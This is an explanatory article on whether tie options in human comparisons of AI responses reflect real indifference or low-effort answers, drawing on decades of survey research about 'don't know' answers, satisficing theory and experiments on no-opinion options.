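# Tie and no-preference options in response comparisons, as real indifference or low-effort answers

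## Comparison tasks, satisficing and what a tie can mean

In a response comparison, a person called a rater reads two answers to the same prompt and says which is better. The answers usually come from two AI language models or two versions of one model. Developers use the raters' judgments to train models, and evaluators use them to rank models. Many comparison tasks offer a tie option, meaning any choice that names no winner, such as "about the same", "both good" or "both bad". Raters choose it often. In *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) examined three public datasets of these judgments and found that ties made up roughly 30 to 40 percent of each.

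A tie is ambiguous because the rater may have read both responses and found neither better, or may have just wanted to finish. Survey researchers have argued for decades over the same ambiguity in the no-opinion options that questionnaires often include, such as "don't know", "no opinion" or "would not vote". Respondents may choose one of these because they have no opinion, or because they want to avoid the work of forming one.

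### What the judgments are for

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives an example from PRISM, a dataset of people's reactions to language models. A user asked who the South African president was, and one model answered "Jacob Zuma". The user preferred another model's answer, which named Cyril Ramaphosa and suggested checking a recent source.

Thousands of such choices can train a reward model, a program that predicts how good people will find a response. It gives each response a score, r, and the usual formula (the Bradley–Terry model) turns the gap between two scores into the chance that a person prefers A to B:

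$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

Two responses with equal scores each have a 50 percent chance of being chosen. A one-point gap gives the higher-scoring response a 73 percent chance, and a two-point gap gives it 88 percent. Training adjusts the scores to make the choices people made as probable as possible. A second round of training then pushes the language model towards responses that score well. The formula allows only two outcomes, A or B, so whoever trains the reward model has to drop the ties, split them or change the formula.

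Rankings raise the same problem. On a public "arena" site, a visitor types a prompt, two unnamed models respond, and the visitor votes. The site then updates each model's rating, much as chess federations do with the Elo system. Tang and colleagues explain that a tie normally takes points from the higher-rated model and gives them to the lower-rated one. This treats the tie as half a win for each model. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) instead describes a tie as "no clear preference" and discards it.

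How ties are counted can change the size of a model's lead. Suppose model A wins 40 of 100 comparisons, model B wins 20, and 40 are ties. If the ties are discarded, A has won two thirds of the rest, a lead of about 120 Elo points. If each tie counts as half a win for each model, A has 60 percent and a lead of about 70 points. Which figure is fairer depends on whether the ties reflect real indifference or low-effort answers.

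A designer can also remove the tie option. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes two common answer scales. The five-point scale runs from "A much better" to "B much better" with a tie in the middle, so it is an unforced choice. The eight-point scale has no middle, so it is a forced choice, meaning the rater must name one response as better. Discarding ties also means discarding data that the buyer paid for. Lambert puts a fairly small contract for human preference data at about $500,000, and reports that the leading laboratories still treat this data as a competitive advantage, even though language models now do much of the judging that people once did.

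### The theory of satisficing

Satisficing means giving an acceptable answer without the full mental work that an accurate one needs. The word comes from Herbert Simon, who used it in the 1950s for settling on an option that is "good enough". Krosnick and Alwin (1987) brought the idea into survey research in *Satisficing*, on the premise that data quality depends partly on how much effort and care respondents put in. Krosnick (1991) set out the full theory in *Response strategies for coping with the cognitive demands of attitude measures*.

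Satisficing theory starts from four steps that a careful respondent goes through: understanding the question, searching memory for relevant information, combining that information into a judgment, and picking the answer that best fits the judgment. Response comparisons change the second step, because the rater mostly reads rather than remembers, and may also have to check facts or run code. The rater forms a preference during the task, whereas a survey respondent may have held an opinion on taxes for years.

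In weak satisficing the respondent takes all four steps, but carelessly, and typically agrees with whatever the question asserts or settles on the first answer that seems all right. A rater does the equivalent by reading response A closely, liking it, skimming response B and voting for A. In strong satisficing the respondent skips one or more steps. Krosnick put "don't know" answers here, along with giving every item on a list the same rating and "mental coin-flipping", which is picking an answer at random. Coin-flipping doesn't need a tie option. A rater who has stopped reading can press "tie" if ties are allowed and "A" if they aren't, and the vote for A looks like a preference.

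Three conditions make satisficing more likely: a difficult task, low ability and low motivation. Krosnick expected them to multiply, as Roberts and colleagues (2019), in *Satisficing in Surveys*, show in their statement of the theory:

$$p(\text{satisficing}) = \frac{a_1 \times \text{task difficulty}}{a_2 \times \text{ability} \times a_3 \times \text{motivation}}$$

The a's are weights. The formula is schematic, since nobody measures ability and motivation in common units, but it implies that a hard question should reduce answer quality only slightly when the respondent is motivated and able, and a great deal when the respondent is tired or lacks the ability to answer it well.

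Roberts and colleagues reviewed 141 studies to see whether such predictions held. Task difficulty had a significant effect on answers in 58 of the 78 studies that examined it, motivation in 39 of 57, and ability in 39 of 64. For "don't know" and similar answers, 24 of 38 studies reported effects in the direction the theory predicts and 8 reported effects against it. The results were more evenly split for giving every item the same rating, with 15 studies for and 12 against. There is weaker support for the prediction that the conditions multiply each other's effects. Of the 64 studies that could have tested whether the conditions reinforce each other, half reported that they did.

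Very few of the studies in the review measured effort directly. Most counted "don't know" answers or some other suspect pattern, and assumed satisficing was the cause. When the pattern didn't appear, researchers tended to conclude that nobody was satisficing in that survey, rather than that the theory was wrong. The review therefore gives good reason to expect more no-opinion answers when a task is hard and people are tired of it, but it doesn't justify treating any single "don't know" or tie as a sign of laziness.

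### Long responses and paid piecework

Comparison work can meet all three conditions for satisficing at once. Long responses make the task difficult. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues, 2025), raters compared pairs of long answers to deliberately challenging questions, and a plain choice between A and B took about seven minutes (419 seconds). Even so, the four raters agreed only moderately on the 100 items they all judged (a Fleiss kappa of 0.47, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven raters compared pairs of 450-word stories on six dimensions and took a median of 5.2 minutes per pair.

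The workload can also be large. The instructions in *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (2026) ask each rater to make 450 judgments and to read the question and both responses carefully every time. At seven minutes a pair, this would take more than 52 hours.

Paying a flat rate per item, as many projects do, can make matters worse. *Counting on Consensus* (2026), which covers research on how people label text, notes that flat rates leave careful workers with very low hourly wages and reward speed over accuracy. Flat rates work especially badly when items vary in difficulty. A rater who presses "tie" after one minute finishes sixty pairs an hour and earns about seven times as much as one who spends seven minutes on each pair and finishes eight or nine.

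It is harder to say how often raters give in to that incentive. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) cites reports of high daily volumes and precarious contracts in data work generally, but notes that direct evidence about preference raters is limited. A related task gives some idea of what can go wrong. For *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), paid crowdworkers had to decide whether "they" in a sentence meant one person or several. The researchers threw out the work of 23 of the 41 workers, partly for inattention, which raised the cost of 100 usable examples from $40.98 to $93.33.

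Careless work is easier to spot on a question about a pronoun, which usually has a right answer, than on a preference question. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) identifies the lack of a true label as a special problem of preference data. A tie is about the safest answer a careless rater can give, because it is hard to prove wrong. Speed alone is also weak evidence of carelessness. The median time per pair in the story comparisons ranged from 108 seconds for one rater to 418 for another. The researchers attributed the fast reading to training in literary analysis and saw no sign of rushing.

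Arena visitors choose their own prompts and aren't paid per vote, so they may well care about the answer, but nobody asks them to read each response to the end.

### Six reasons for pressing "tie"

Suppose a user wants a Python script that removes duplicate rows from a file too large to fit in memory. Response A reads the file in pieces and stores a short hash of every row it has read. Response B loads the rows into a small database that rejects duplicates. Both responses run to several screens of code, explanation and caveats. Six raters compare the two responses, and all six choose "tie".

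1. One has run both scripts, read both explanations and would be equally happy with either. For this rater the responses have equal value.
2. Another thinks B's explanation might be a shade clearer, but isn't sure, and doesn't consider it worth reporting.
3. The next finds A faster and B easier to adapt. The user never said which matters more, and the rater sees no way to set one strength against the other.
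4. Both scripts mangle rows that contain line breaks. A rater who handles such files every week would accept neither response.
5. One rater has never programmed. This person reads every word and still cannot tell which script would work.
6. The last rater programs for a living and could have found a preference. After A's opening paragraph and a look at how far down B goes, this rater presses "tie" and moves on.

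Only the sixth rater is satisficing. That rater could have found a preference but gave a low-effort tie to avoid the work of comparing. Yet the dataset may record the same entry for all six raters, with the prompt, the two responses and the word "tie".

The rater who half-notices the clearer explanation is at their discrimination threshold, the smallest difference in quality they can reliably notice or are willing to report. Rating systems have a rough counterpart called the draw margin. In Tang and colleagues' version for Elo ratings, the system predicts a tie whenever the two models' expected chances of winning differ by no more than a set amount. With a margin of 0.2, it predicts a tie until the stronger model's chance passes 60 percent. This margin is the same for everyone, but thresholds vary between raters, so two raters can see the same small difference and one will report it while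 the other calls a tie.

CH-Wang and colleagues observe that one response is rarely better than the other in every respect, so mixed strengths are probably common. In these cases, honest indifference shades into low effort. A rater who weighs speed against adaptability and finds them balanced is honestly indifferent, while one who stops after noting that each response has some merit hasn't combined those merits into a judgment.

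Extra answer options can separate some of these cases. *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026) offers "Both bad / cannot judge" in addition to an ordinary tie. This option separates the broken scripts from the equally good ones, but it groups experts who reject both responses with novices who don't understand them. Extra options also can't rule out low-effort answers, because someone in a hurry can choose any of them.

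### Where the views part

The long dispute over no-opinion options comes down to two questions, and both apply to ties. The first is who chooses the option. It may attract mainly people with nothing to report, like the first five raters in their different ways, or it may attract people like the sixth, who could have found an answer.

Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser use the term "floater" for a respondent who picks a no-opinion option when it is offered and gives an opinion when it is not. Both sides of the dispute over no-opinion options accept that floaters exist, and Krosnick and Alwin treat their behaviour as a form of satisficing. The two sides disagree about how meaningful floaters' opinions are. A floater's opinion may be a non-attitude, an answer from someone who has no opinion on the question, in which case the no-opinion option keeps meaningless answers out of the data. Or it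 may be a real opinion that the person withholds when the option is offered, a possibility that Krosnick and colleagues tested in 2002.

Even if most ties come from low effort, forcing a choice may not improve the data. Without a tie option, the rater among the six who saw a slightly clearer explanation would probably vote for B, which would add information. The one who found the responses equal would pick at random, which would add noise but favour neither side in the long run. The novice might go by length or a confident tone, and if many novices did the same, their errors would not cancel out. The hurried programmer might read the responses properly, but might just as easily click on whichever came first.

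## The case that no-opinion answers record missing opinions

The idea that opinion surveys collect many meaningless answers comes mostly from the American political scientist Philip Converse. Interviewers asked the same sample of Americans the same policy questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960, and Converse noticed how often people changed sides. On a typical question, only about 13 in 20 people gave an answer on the same side two years later, compared with the 10 in 20 expected if people had answered by flipping a coin.

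Smith (1981), in *Nonattitudes*, a review of the dispute, lists Converse's reasons for doubting that these people had changed their minds. The totals for each side barely moved, so changes in one direction would have had to almost exactly cancel those in the other. The 1956 answers also predicted the 1960 answers about as well as they predicted the 1958 ones, whereas real changes of mind should have added up over the longer gap.

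In 1964, Converse proposed instead that the public divides into two groups on any given issue. One group has a firm opinion and never changes it, while the other has no opinion and picks a side at random each time, so its answers are non-attitudes.

The third round of interviews allowed a test of this "black-and-white" model. Suppose 1,000 people answer a two-sided question, and 300 of them have firm opinions. The other 700 guess, and half of them pick the same side in both of the first two interviews. In total, 650 people give the same answer twice and 350 switch. All the switchers must be guessers, so their second answer should not help predict their third. Among the 650 who didn't switch, the 300 with firm opinions and half of the 350 guessers should give the same answer again in the third interview, which makes 475 people, or 73 percent.

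Answers to one question, about leaving electric power and housing to private business, fitted the model almost perfectly. Converse estimated that fewer than 20 percent of the electorate had firm opinions on that question. Answers to other questions fitted less closely, and Converse allowed for a small extra group who had really changed their minds.

Converse thought that people give opinions they don't have because they want to hide their ignorance or oblige the interviewer, or because they feel that a question deserves an answer. Smith found support for this in surveys about laws that almost nobody could have known. When Schuman and Presser asked a national sample about two very obscure bills, 26 to 31 percent gave an opinion. In the Cincinnati area, a third of respondents took sides on a law that didn't exist.

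Many of these answers weren't random, though. One of the obscure bills, the Monetary Control Act, dealt with bank regulation. Respondents guessed from the name that it would fight inflation, and they supported it because they opposed inflation. They had no opinion on the matter itself, but their answers still leaned one way, as do those of the novice rater who goes by a confident tone.

Converse's critics blamed unstable answers more on the questions than on the respondents. Christopher Achen reanalysed the same interviews in 1975 and concluded that imprecise questions could draw unstable answers from people with stable views. Converse replied that politicians gave coherent answers to nearly the same questions, though Smith points out that no American politicians were interviewed again to check whether their answers held steady. Stronger evidence for Converse is that respondents who had raised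 an issue unprompted gave much steadier answers on it. Smith took a middle position, accepting that hidden non-attitudes are common but seeing a continuum from firm opinions through vague leanings to no opinion.

### Filter questions and the "would not vote" answer

If being asked a question pushes people to invent an opinion, the survey should first use a filter question to give them a respectable way to say they have none. In 1960 the interviewers read out a policy statement, asked whether the respondent had an opinion on it, and only if the respondent said yes asked whether they agreed or disagreed.

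A gentler method is to list "don't know" among the answers. Smith reports that when the long-running American General Social Survey did this in 1978 for a question about whether people were liberal or conservative, "don't know" answers rose from 4.7 to 22.4 percent.

The interviewers in 1956 had also told people that they didn't expect everyone to have an opinion on everything, so the signs of guessing Converse found came from people who had already turned down an invitation to say "no opinion". A survey without that invitation would presumably collect even more guesses. But his finding also shows that many people without an opinion will decline a no-opinion option.

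Not everyone who avoids taking sides lacks an opinion. The 1956 survey coded "no opinion" separately from "not sure, it depends". On average, 60 percent of the answers that took no side were "no opinion" and 34 percent were "not sure, it depends". In 1960 the figures were 53 and 41 percent. A rater who can't weigh a script's speed against its adaptability belongs in the "it depends" group, while a rater who can't read code has no opinion.

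Converse's worry also came up in environmental damage claims. After the Exxon Valdez oil spill in Alaska, economists used surveys to estimate the dollar value of the harm to Americans who would never visit the coast. The method, contingent valuation, typically asks people how they would vote on a protection programme that would cost their household a stated amount. In 1993 a panel chaired by the economists Kenneth Arrow and Robert Solow advised the US government on whether such surveys were reliable. One of its many recommendations was to include an explicit "would not vote" answer. Voters can stay at home in a real referendum, and the panel knew that many people will answer a question without apparent difficulty even when they don't understand it well.

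The panel also wanted interviewers to ask people why they had abstained. Its suggested categories included rough indifference between yes and no, inability to decide without more time or information, and boredom with the survey. A rater's reasons for pressing "tie" could be sorted into much the same categories.

Carson, Hanemann and colleagues, including Krosnick and Presser, tested the panel's advice in *Referendum Design and Contingent Valuation* (1998). Interviewers asked 622 people whether they would pay to protect Alaska's Prince William Sound from another spill, and gave about half of them the option of answering "would not vote". The option raised the share who gave neither a "for" nor an "against" answer from 6.7 to 17.7 percent.

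If the extra abstainers would otherwise have voted at random, half of them would have voted for the programme, so letting them abstain should have lowered support from about 53 percent of everyone asked to about 47 percent. It was 52 percent. Carson and colleagues concluded that most of the abstainers would have voted against the programme. That may well be right, but each group had only about 300 people, so chance alone could easily account for the five points between 47 and 52. These respondents also had less need to guess than most people in a survey, because they had just heard about 20 minutes of information and several reasons to vote no.

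### What should happen without the option

If Converse was right, dropping a survey's no-opinion option should bring in mostly random answers, and the people who give them should feel unsure. Guessing should also pull the overall result towards 50–50. Let p be the share of people with real opinions who support a policy, and g the share of all answers that are guesses. Then

$$\text{measured support} = (1-g)\,p + \frac{g}{2}$$

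If real support is 70 percent, measured support is 67 percent when 15 percent of people guess and 62 percent when 40 percent do. If real opinion is evenly divided, guessing doesn't change measured support, however many people guess. Many people can therefore be guessing even if the total shifts only slightly.

The formula also describes half-votes, which count a tie as half a win for each model. In the earlier example of 40 wins, 20 losses and 40 ties, half-votes gave model A 60 percent. If the raters had to choose and those who had reported ties flipped coins, A would also score 60 percent on average, with some extra noise. Forcing indifferent raters to guess therefore adds no information for someone who already counts ties as half-votes.

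Under satisficing theory, floaters have real opinions. If those opinions resemble everyone else's, removing the no-opinion option should produce more answers without changing the split between the two sides. But people without opinions may rely on a cue, as they did with the Monetary Control Act, and this could shift the split in either direction.

### Elkjær and Wlezien's experiment

Elkjær and Wlezien (2024) tested these competing predictions in *Estimating public opinion from surveys*. In late 2022 they surveyed 4,810 American adults from the online panel Prolific, in a sample that matched the population on age, gender and ethnicity. The questions covered eight policy issues: abortion (the *Roe v. Wade* ruling), border security, capital gains tax cuts, the estate tax, an infrastructure bill, the minimum wage, transgender military service and vaccine mandates. Each question had two answers,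 such as "support" and "oppose". A random half of the respondents also saw "don't know" as the last option. Everyone could skip questions. People who gave an opinion then rated how sure they were, and the survey ended with five factual questions about politics.

A skip button is evidently a poor substitute for a no-opinion option, at least in an online survey like this one. Respondents without the "don't know" option left 10 of 19,240 questions unanswered, or 0.05 percent. Respondents with the option chose it or skipped on 2,868 of 19,240 questions, or 15 percent. The "don't know" rate was 38.5 percent for the estate tax, 20 percent for capital gains tax, and between about 6 and 13 percent for the other six questions.

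The survey asked about the estate tax again a few pages later, this time without a "don't know" option. One respondent, who still had no idea, wrote in to complain that the second answer was "forced and therefore invalid".

As the missing-opinion account predicts, people who gave an opinion when they could have said "don't know" were more confident in it than people who never had that option, by an average of 0.2 standard deviations. The difference was 0.07 on the minimum wage and 0.6 on the estate tax. Across the eight questions, 91 percent of people felt fairly or extremely sure of their answers. Elkjær and Wlezien take the difference as support for their view, since satisficing theory gives no obvious reason to expect it. But average confidence would also rise if the people who chose "don't know" had real but hesitant opinions, which weakens this evidence.

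The option had little effect on overall opinion. Among people who took a side, it moved the split on vaccine mandates 3 percentage points further from 50–50, the only statistically significant change. The splits on abortion, infrastructure and the minimum wage moved 1.5 to 1.9 points in the same direction, and those on border security and transgender service also moved that way, by less than a point. The splits on the two tax questions moved slightly closer to 50–50. Pooled, the eight questions shifted by 1 point, which could be chance (p = 0.12).

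If "don't know" answers stay in the total, however, average support falls from 67.3 to 58.8 percent when the option is available, and three questions no longer have a majority. Most people wanted to repeal the estate tax when the option was missing, but "don't know" was the most common answer when it was offered.

Random answers should come mainly from people who know little about politics, so Elkjær and Wlezien looked separately at the 18 percent of respondents who got no more than one of the five factual questions right.

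| Question | Shift away from 50–50 among low-information respondents when "don't know" was available | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Estate tax | 10 points | 0.019 |
| Abortion | 7.2 points | 0.012 |
| Infrastructure bill | 5.6 points | 0.023 |
| Transgender military service | 5.0 points | 0.096 |
| Minimum wage | 3.0 points | 0.21 |
| Capital gains tax | not in the predicted direction | – |
| Border security | not in the predicted direction | – |
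| Vaccine mandates | not in the predicted direction | – |

Low-information respondents split almost evenly on the estate tax when they had to choose. When they could say "don't know", only 39 percent of those who gave an opinion wanted to keep the tax. On the five questions where the prediction held, offering "don't know" made practically no difference among the best-informed respondents.

Three of the eight shifts are statistically significant at the 5 percent level. If the option had no effect, eight tests would produce fewer than one such result on average, so chance is unlikely to explain all three. But the prediction failed on the other three questions, including vaccine mandates, the only question with a significant shift overall. Guessing by the least informed doesn't explain that shift. Elkjær and Wlezien suggest that less informed people may have satisficed on these questions, or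 answered from rules of thumb or whatever considerations came to mind.

The option also changed comparisons between the best-informed and least-informed groups. On infrastructure and abortion, it reversed which group appeared more supportive. Without the option, the gap between the groups was wider on transgender service and narrower on the estate tax. Comparisons of expert and novice raters could have the same problem if the novices are guessing.

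Elkjær and Wlezien conclude that both accounts are partly right. They estimate that 37 percent of the people who would have said "don't know" if it had been offered answered at random, and the rest had a preference. The random share was 73 percent among low-information respondents and 4 percent among the best informed. These estimates assume that everyone who wasn't guessing would have split in the same way as the people who gave an opinion when "don't know" was available. Someone with no opinion who followed a cue fits neither group, and could push the estimate up or down.

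Their practical advice follows from the same division. On well-known issues, where most people have a view, a "don't know" option mainly reduces the number of answers. On obscure issues, it also keeps out guesses that can distort the results for less informed groups, so the researcher has to weigh that distortion against a smaller sample. For someone who has never programmed, choosing between two long Python scripts is more like answering a question about an obscure issue, such as the estate tax, than about a well-known one, such as abortion.

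### Whether "don't know" means not knowing

Factual questions offer a more direct test than opinion questions, such as those about the estate tax, because they have correct answers and researchers can check whether people who say "don't know" actually know. The political scientist Jeffery Mondak and colleagues had argued that these people often know something, and that cautious people say "don't know" where bolder people guess. They therefore thought a quiz should drop the option.

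Robert Luskin and John Bullock ran national survey experiments that encouraged "don't know" answers in some versions and discouraged them in others. They found that "don't know" answers hid little knowledge, whether the questions were open or multiple-choice. The blog post *Don't Know means, apparently, Don't Know* (2011) took its title from their conclusion. In *An experiment on the measurement of political knowledge in surveys*, Sturgis, Allum and Smith (2008) asked people who had said "don't know" for their best guess, and also found little partial knowledge. *Supporting Information for Guessing and Forgetting*, which draws on these and other studies, estimates that about 3 percent of people who know a fact still mark "don't know" on a multiple-choice question.

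Jessee (2015), in *"Don't Know" Responses, Personality, and the Measurement of Political Knowledge*, used a statistical model and found that "don't know" indicated less knowledge than even a wrong answer. This is the opposite of what we would expect if "don't know" concealed partial knowledge. The result held for people who scored high or low on each of five standard personality traits, which makes it unlikely that shy people are hiding what they know.

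This is good evidence that people are usually honest when they say they don't know a fact. It applies fairly well to a rater who presses "cannot judge" on a medical or programming question, but less well to preferences. A person who has never heard the chief justice's name can't produce it by thinking harder, but a rater who has skimmed two poems can often find a favourite by reading them again, so a no-preference answer is more likely than a "don't know" to hide an answer that more effort would have produced.

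The most useful related finding for opinion questions comes from Graham (2021), *"We Don't Know" Means "They're Not Sure"*, which analysed 161 questions from 11 surveys that ran between 1993 and 2019. The share of respondents who said "don't know" explained about half of the variation between questions in how confident the other respondents were. So a high "don't know" rate partly reflects the question itself, not just lazy respondents. This is also consistent with satisficing theory, since hard questions should both lower people's confidence and tempt them to take the easy answer. If ties behave in the same way, people who do pick a winner in a pair that draws many ties will tend to be unsure of their choice.

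### Response times in the Leiden experiment

If people use "don't know" to get through a survey faster, a questionnaire that offers it should take less time. Van de Maat (2019) tested this on 5,728 members of a Dutch web panel in *Public opinion without opinions?*, a Leiden University thesis with three survey experiments on such answers. Everyone answered the same 14 opinion questions in one of four formats.

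| Format | Non-answers | Average total time |
|---|---|---|
| "Don't know" in the question and in the answer list | 16% | 196 seconds |
| "Don't know" in the answer list only | 14% | 186 seconds |
| No "don't know", but skipping allowed | 1% | 183 seconds |
| An answer required | 0% | 181 seconds |

People took longer when the survey offered "don't know", and van de Maat concluded that they chose it after careful thought, but the times are limited evidence for that. Only the format that mentioned "don't know" twice was significantly slower than the others. It took 15 seconds longer than the format that required an answer, or about one second per question, and respondents may have spent that second reading the extra words. The times are also averages, so a minority could have clicked "don't know" quickly without lowering them much. They are still evidence against widespread use of "don't know"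 to finish faster.

Some people who weren't offered "don't know" seem to have avoided taking sides by choosing a neutral answer instead. Four of the questions used a seven-point scale with a neutral middle. On the question about income differences, 20 or 21 percent chose the middle when "don't know" was available, and 28 to 30 percent did when it wasn't.

Among people who gave an opinion, the balance between the two sides hardly changed from one format to another, which fits satisficing theory better than random guessing. But on the question with the most "don't know" answers, whether the United Nations has too little power, people who gave an opinion split almost evenly. As many as 39 percent said "don't know" to it, and if all of them had guessed at random instead, the balance would have been much the same.

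## The case that no-opinion options invite low effort

Some people who say "don't know" have an opinion but would need a minute's thought to find it. A no-opinion option lets them skip that effort, so the survey loses their answers. Krosnick, Holbrook and colleagues (2002) made the fullest case for this view in *The Impact of "No Opinion" Response Options on Data Quality*, using nine experiments in three household surveys. Elkjær and Wlezien dispute their conclusion but acknowledge that it became conventional wisdom among survey researchers.

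If people choose a no-opinion option to save effort, it should appeal most to those who are likely to cut corners according to satisficing theory, such as people who are tired or find the questions hard. If floaters, who choose the option when it is offered but answer when it isn't, have real opinions, their answers should be about as good as anyone else's when the option is left out. Both predictions need testing, because a person can be tired and also have no opinion.

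### Steady answers to a question about parties

One of the surveys asked people a question about the political parties and repeated it later, offering a no-opinion option to some respondents but not others. The option raised no-opinion answers from 1.0 to 12.5 percent. On Converse's account, most of these additional people would guess if they didn't have the option. A guess in one interview can't predict the answer in the next, so the group without the option should have answered less consistently.

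Consistency over time was only slightly higher with the option (0.73) than without it (0.70), on a scale where 0 means earlier answers don't help predict later ones and 1 means they predict them perfectly.

To see how large a gap guessing would produce, Krosnick and colleagues ran a simulation in which random answers took the place of the no-opinion answers. Consistency fell to 0.59. A rough formula shows why it fell so far. Let c be the consistency among people with real opinions, and h the share of people who guess in at least one interview. Guessers contribute nothing to consistency, so

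$$\text{measured consistency} \approx (1-h)\,c$$

If c is 0.73, a result of 0.59 requires h to be about 19 percent. That fits a no-opinion rate of 12.5 percent per interview, since some people would guess in one interview but not the other.

The same formula gives an h of about 4 percent for the observed 0.70, roughly a fifth of what the simulation implies. At face value, about four in five floaters had an opinion as steady as other people's. This is the best single piece of evidence for the satisficing view because it concerns the quality of floaters' answers, not just who the floaters are.

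The estimated gap of 0.03 is still imprecise. If each version of the question went to 300 people, the margin of error would be about 0.08. That would rule out the gap of 0.14 expected if every floater guessed, but not the gap of 0.07 expected if half of them did. Krosnick and colleagues concluded that leaving out the option did not compromise the quality of the answers, but failing to find a significant loss doesn't establish that. They would have needed to name the largest loss they could accept, and then show that the real loss was smaller. Their simulation is a useful benchmark only for the extreme case in which all floaters guess.

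Answers can also be consistent without reflecting much thought. A respondent who knows nothing about a party except that their family has always voted for it will give the same answer twice, and so will a rater who always picks the longer response. Alwin and Krosnick (1991), in *The Reliability of Survey Attitude Measurement*, called it a "grave error" to infer that a question measures the right thing because it gets consistent answers. Their results suggest that consistency is easy to find in answers about parties. Reliability, a measure of how free answers are of random noise, averaged 0.71 for questions about which party people identified with and 0.54 for questions about policy, the subject of most of the non-attitudes that worried Converse.

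### A vote after a 20-minute briefing

A second survey ruled out one common reason for having no opinion, never having heard of the issue. Respondents listened to about 20 minutes of information on a proposed programme and then said how they would vote on it, much as in the Prince William Sound survey by Carson and colleagues. Abstentions rose from 4.7 to 17.2 percent when the survey offered the option of not voting.

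Ignorance of the topic does not easily explain those extra abstentions. But people can understand a proposal and still be unable to decide, as the Arrow–Solow panel had recognised.

Different respondents heard different prices for the programme, which made it possible to test whether they meant their votes. People who mean their votes should be less willing to support a programme when it costs more, while guessers would ignore the price. If floaters were guessing, support should therefore have fallen less as the price rose in the version without the option, but it fell at least as much.

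A survey of ordinary size could easily miss guessing with this test, though. Suppose that support among people with real opinions drops from 60 percent at a low price to 40 percent at a high one. The extra voters made up about 13 percent of all votes in the version without the option. If every one of them tossed a coin, measured support would still drop from 58.7 to 41.3 percent, a fall of 17.4 points instead of 20. With equal numbers of people at each price and in each version, a survey would need more than 20,000 respondents for that 2.6-point difference to be statistically significant.

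Krosnick and colleagues ran a simulation here too, comparing the observed response to price with the one they would expect from random votes. The difference reached only p < 0.10, short of the usual 0.05. Some of their tests were also one-tailed, meaning they counted only differences in the predicted direction. This halves the p-value, so a one-tailed result of 0.04 would be 0.08 in a two-tailed test. A one-tailed test is reasonable if a difference in the other direction would be of no interest, but in a dispute between two theories it usually is of interest, because the rival theory may predict it.

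Abstention was more common among people who voted in secret than among those who told the interviewer their vote. Satisficing theory can explain this, since people who don't have to account for their answers have less reason to work at them. But Converse would have predicted the same result, since people with no opinion can abstain more easily when there is no interviewer to please or impress.

Less educated respondents were also more likely to choose the option. Krosnick and colleagues used education as a proxy for cognitive skill, one of the conditions in satisficing theory. But more educated people are also more likely to have opinions. Smith's review lists education among the traits that researchers in Converse's tradition associated with stable political attitudes. Alwin and Krosnick found that reliability in a 1980 election panel rose from 0.61 among people who hadn't finished secondary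 school to 0.77 among college graduates. They thought this was partly because schooling gets people to think about public affairs and so leaves fewer non-attitudes. Less educated people may therefore abstain because the task is harder for them, because they have no opinion, or both.

A no-opinion option that appeals more to less educated people, whatever the reason, changes whose views a survey reports. If those people do have opinions, the published result overrepresents the views of people with more schooling, and a larger sample won't correct it. This bias is a stronger objection to the option than the loss of some answers.

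### Tired and half-hearted respondents

In the third survey, offering a no-opinion option raised no-opinion answers from 6 to 29 percent. The effect was larger late in the interview, which is hard to explain if the option only identifies people who have no opinion. Over half an hour, respondents are more likely to get tired than to lose their opinions on public issues. The comparison is most convincing when some respondents get the same questions early and others get them late, because otherwise the later questions may just be harder.

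Even when more people choose a no-opinion option late in an interview, fatigue explains only some of those choices. Suppose 20 percent of people choose the option at the start and 26 percent at the end. Fatigue would account for the extra 6 points. The 20 percent who chose it while they were fresh could also be satisficing, or could have no opinion, and the change over time doesn't show which.

The effect was also larger among people who reported putting less effort into their answers. This seems to be direct evidence of satisficing, but someone with no view on a set of issues has little to think about and might truthfully report making little effort. People who rushed may also be reluctant to admit it. Even so, few other studies had measured self-reported effort. Roberts and colleagues found it in only three of the 141 articles they reviewed.

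The jump from 6 to 29 percent means that the share of people giving an opinion fell from 94 to 71 percent. Losing that many answers widens a survey's margins of error by about 15 percent. Keeping them has a cost too if some are guesses, because guesses shrink any real difference between groups, such as the difference between older and younger voters. The size of each cost depends on m, the share of all answers that come from floaters when the option is missing, and q, the share of those floaters who guess. If the floaters who don't guess resemble everyone else, the two costs balance when

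$$q = \frac{1-\sqrt{1-m}}{m}$$

In this survey m was about 24 percent, which puts the break-even point at 53 percent. The break-even point is closer to 50 percent when m is smaller. A researcher looking for differences between groups therefore does better without the option as long as fewer than about half of the floaters guess. For this purpose, the satisficing argument for leaving the option out holds even if some floaters have no real opinion, though the measured differences will still be somewhat too small.

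### Earlier experiments with floaters

Schuman and Presser had run 19 experiments on no-opinion options by 1981, when they published *Questions and Answers in Attitude Surveys*. According to Smith, an explicit option in their surveys typically raised "don't know" answers by 20 to 25 percentage points. One of the experiments, from 1974, added a no-opinion option to a question about how the courts treat criminals. The American General Social Survey repeated it in 1982 and got much the same result, according to *Replication of Two GSS Question Form Effect Experiments* (1988).

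In Schuman and Presser's experiments, adding a no-opinion option usually did little to change the balance between the two sides among people who still gave an opinion. That fits satisficing theory, but random guessing would also have left the balance much the same on any question that divided people about evenly.

*Should We Take Don't Know for an Answer?* (Gilljam and Granberg, 1993) analysed a survey that asked the same group of Swedes three questions about nuclear power before a national referendum on it. The first question offered "don't know", and 15 percent chose it. The other two came later in the interview without that option, and only 3 and 4 percent failed to give an opinion. Most of the people who had said "don't know" therefore gave an opinion when they no longer had that option.

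The later answers of people who had first said "don't know" had some meaning. Their answers to the two later questions correctly predicted 76 percent of their votes in the referendum, where coin-flipping would have got about half right. For people who had given an opinion on the first question, the later answers predicted 94 percent. The correlation between the two later answers was 0.41 among those who had said "don't know" and 0.82 among everyone else.

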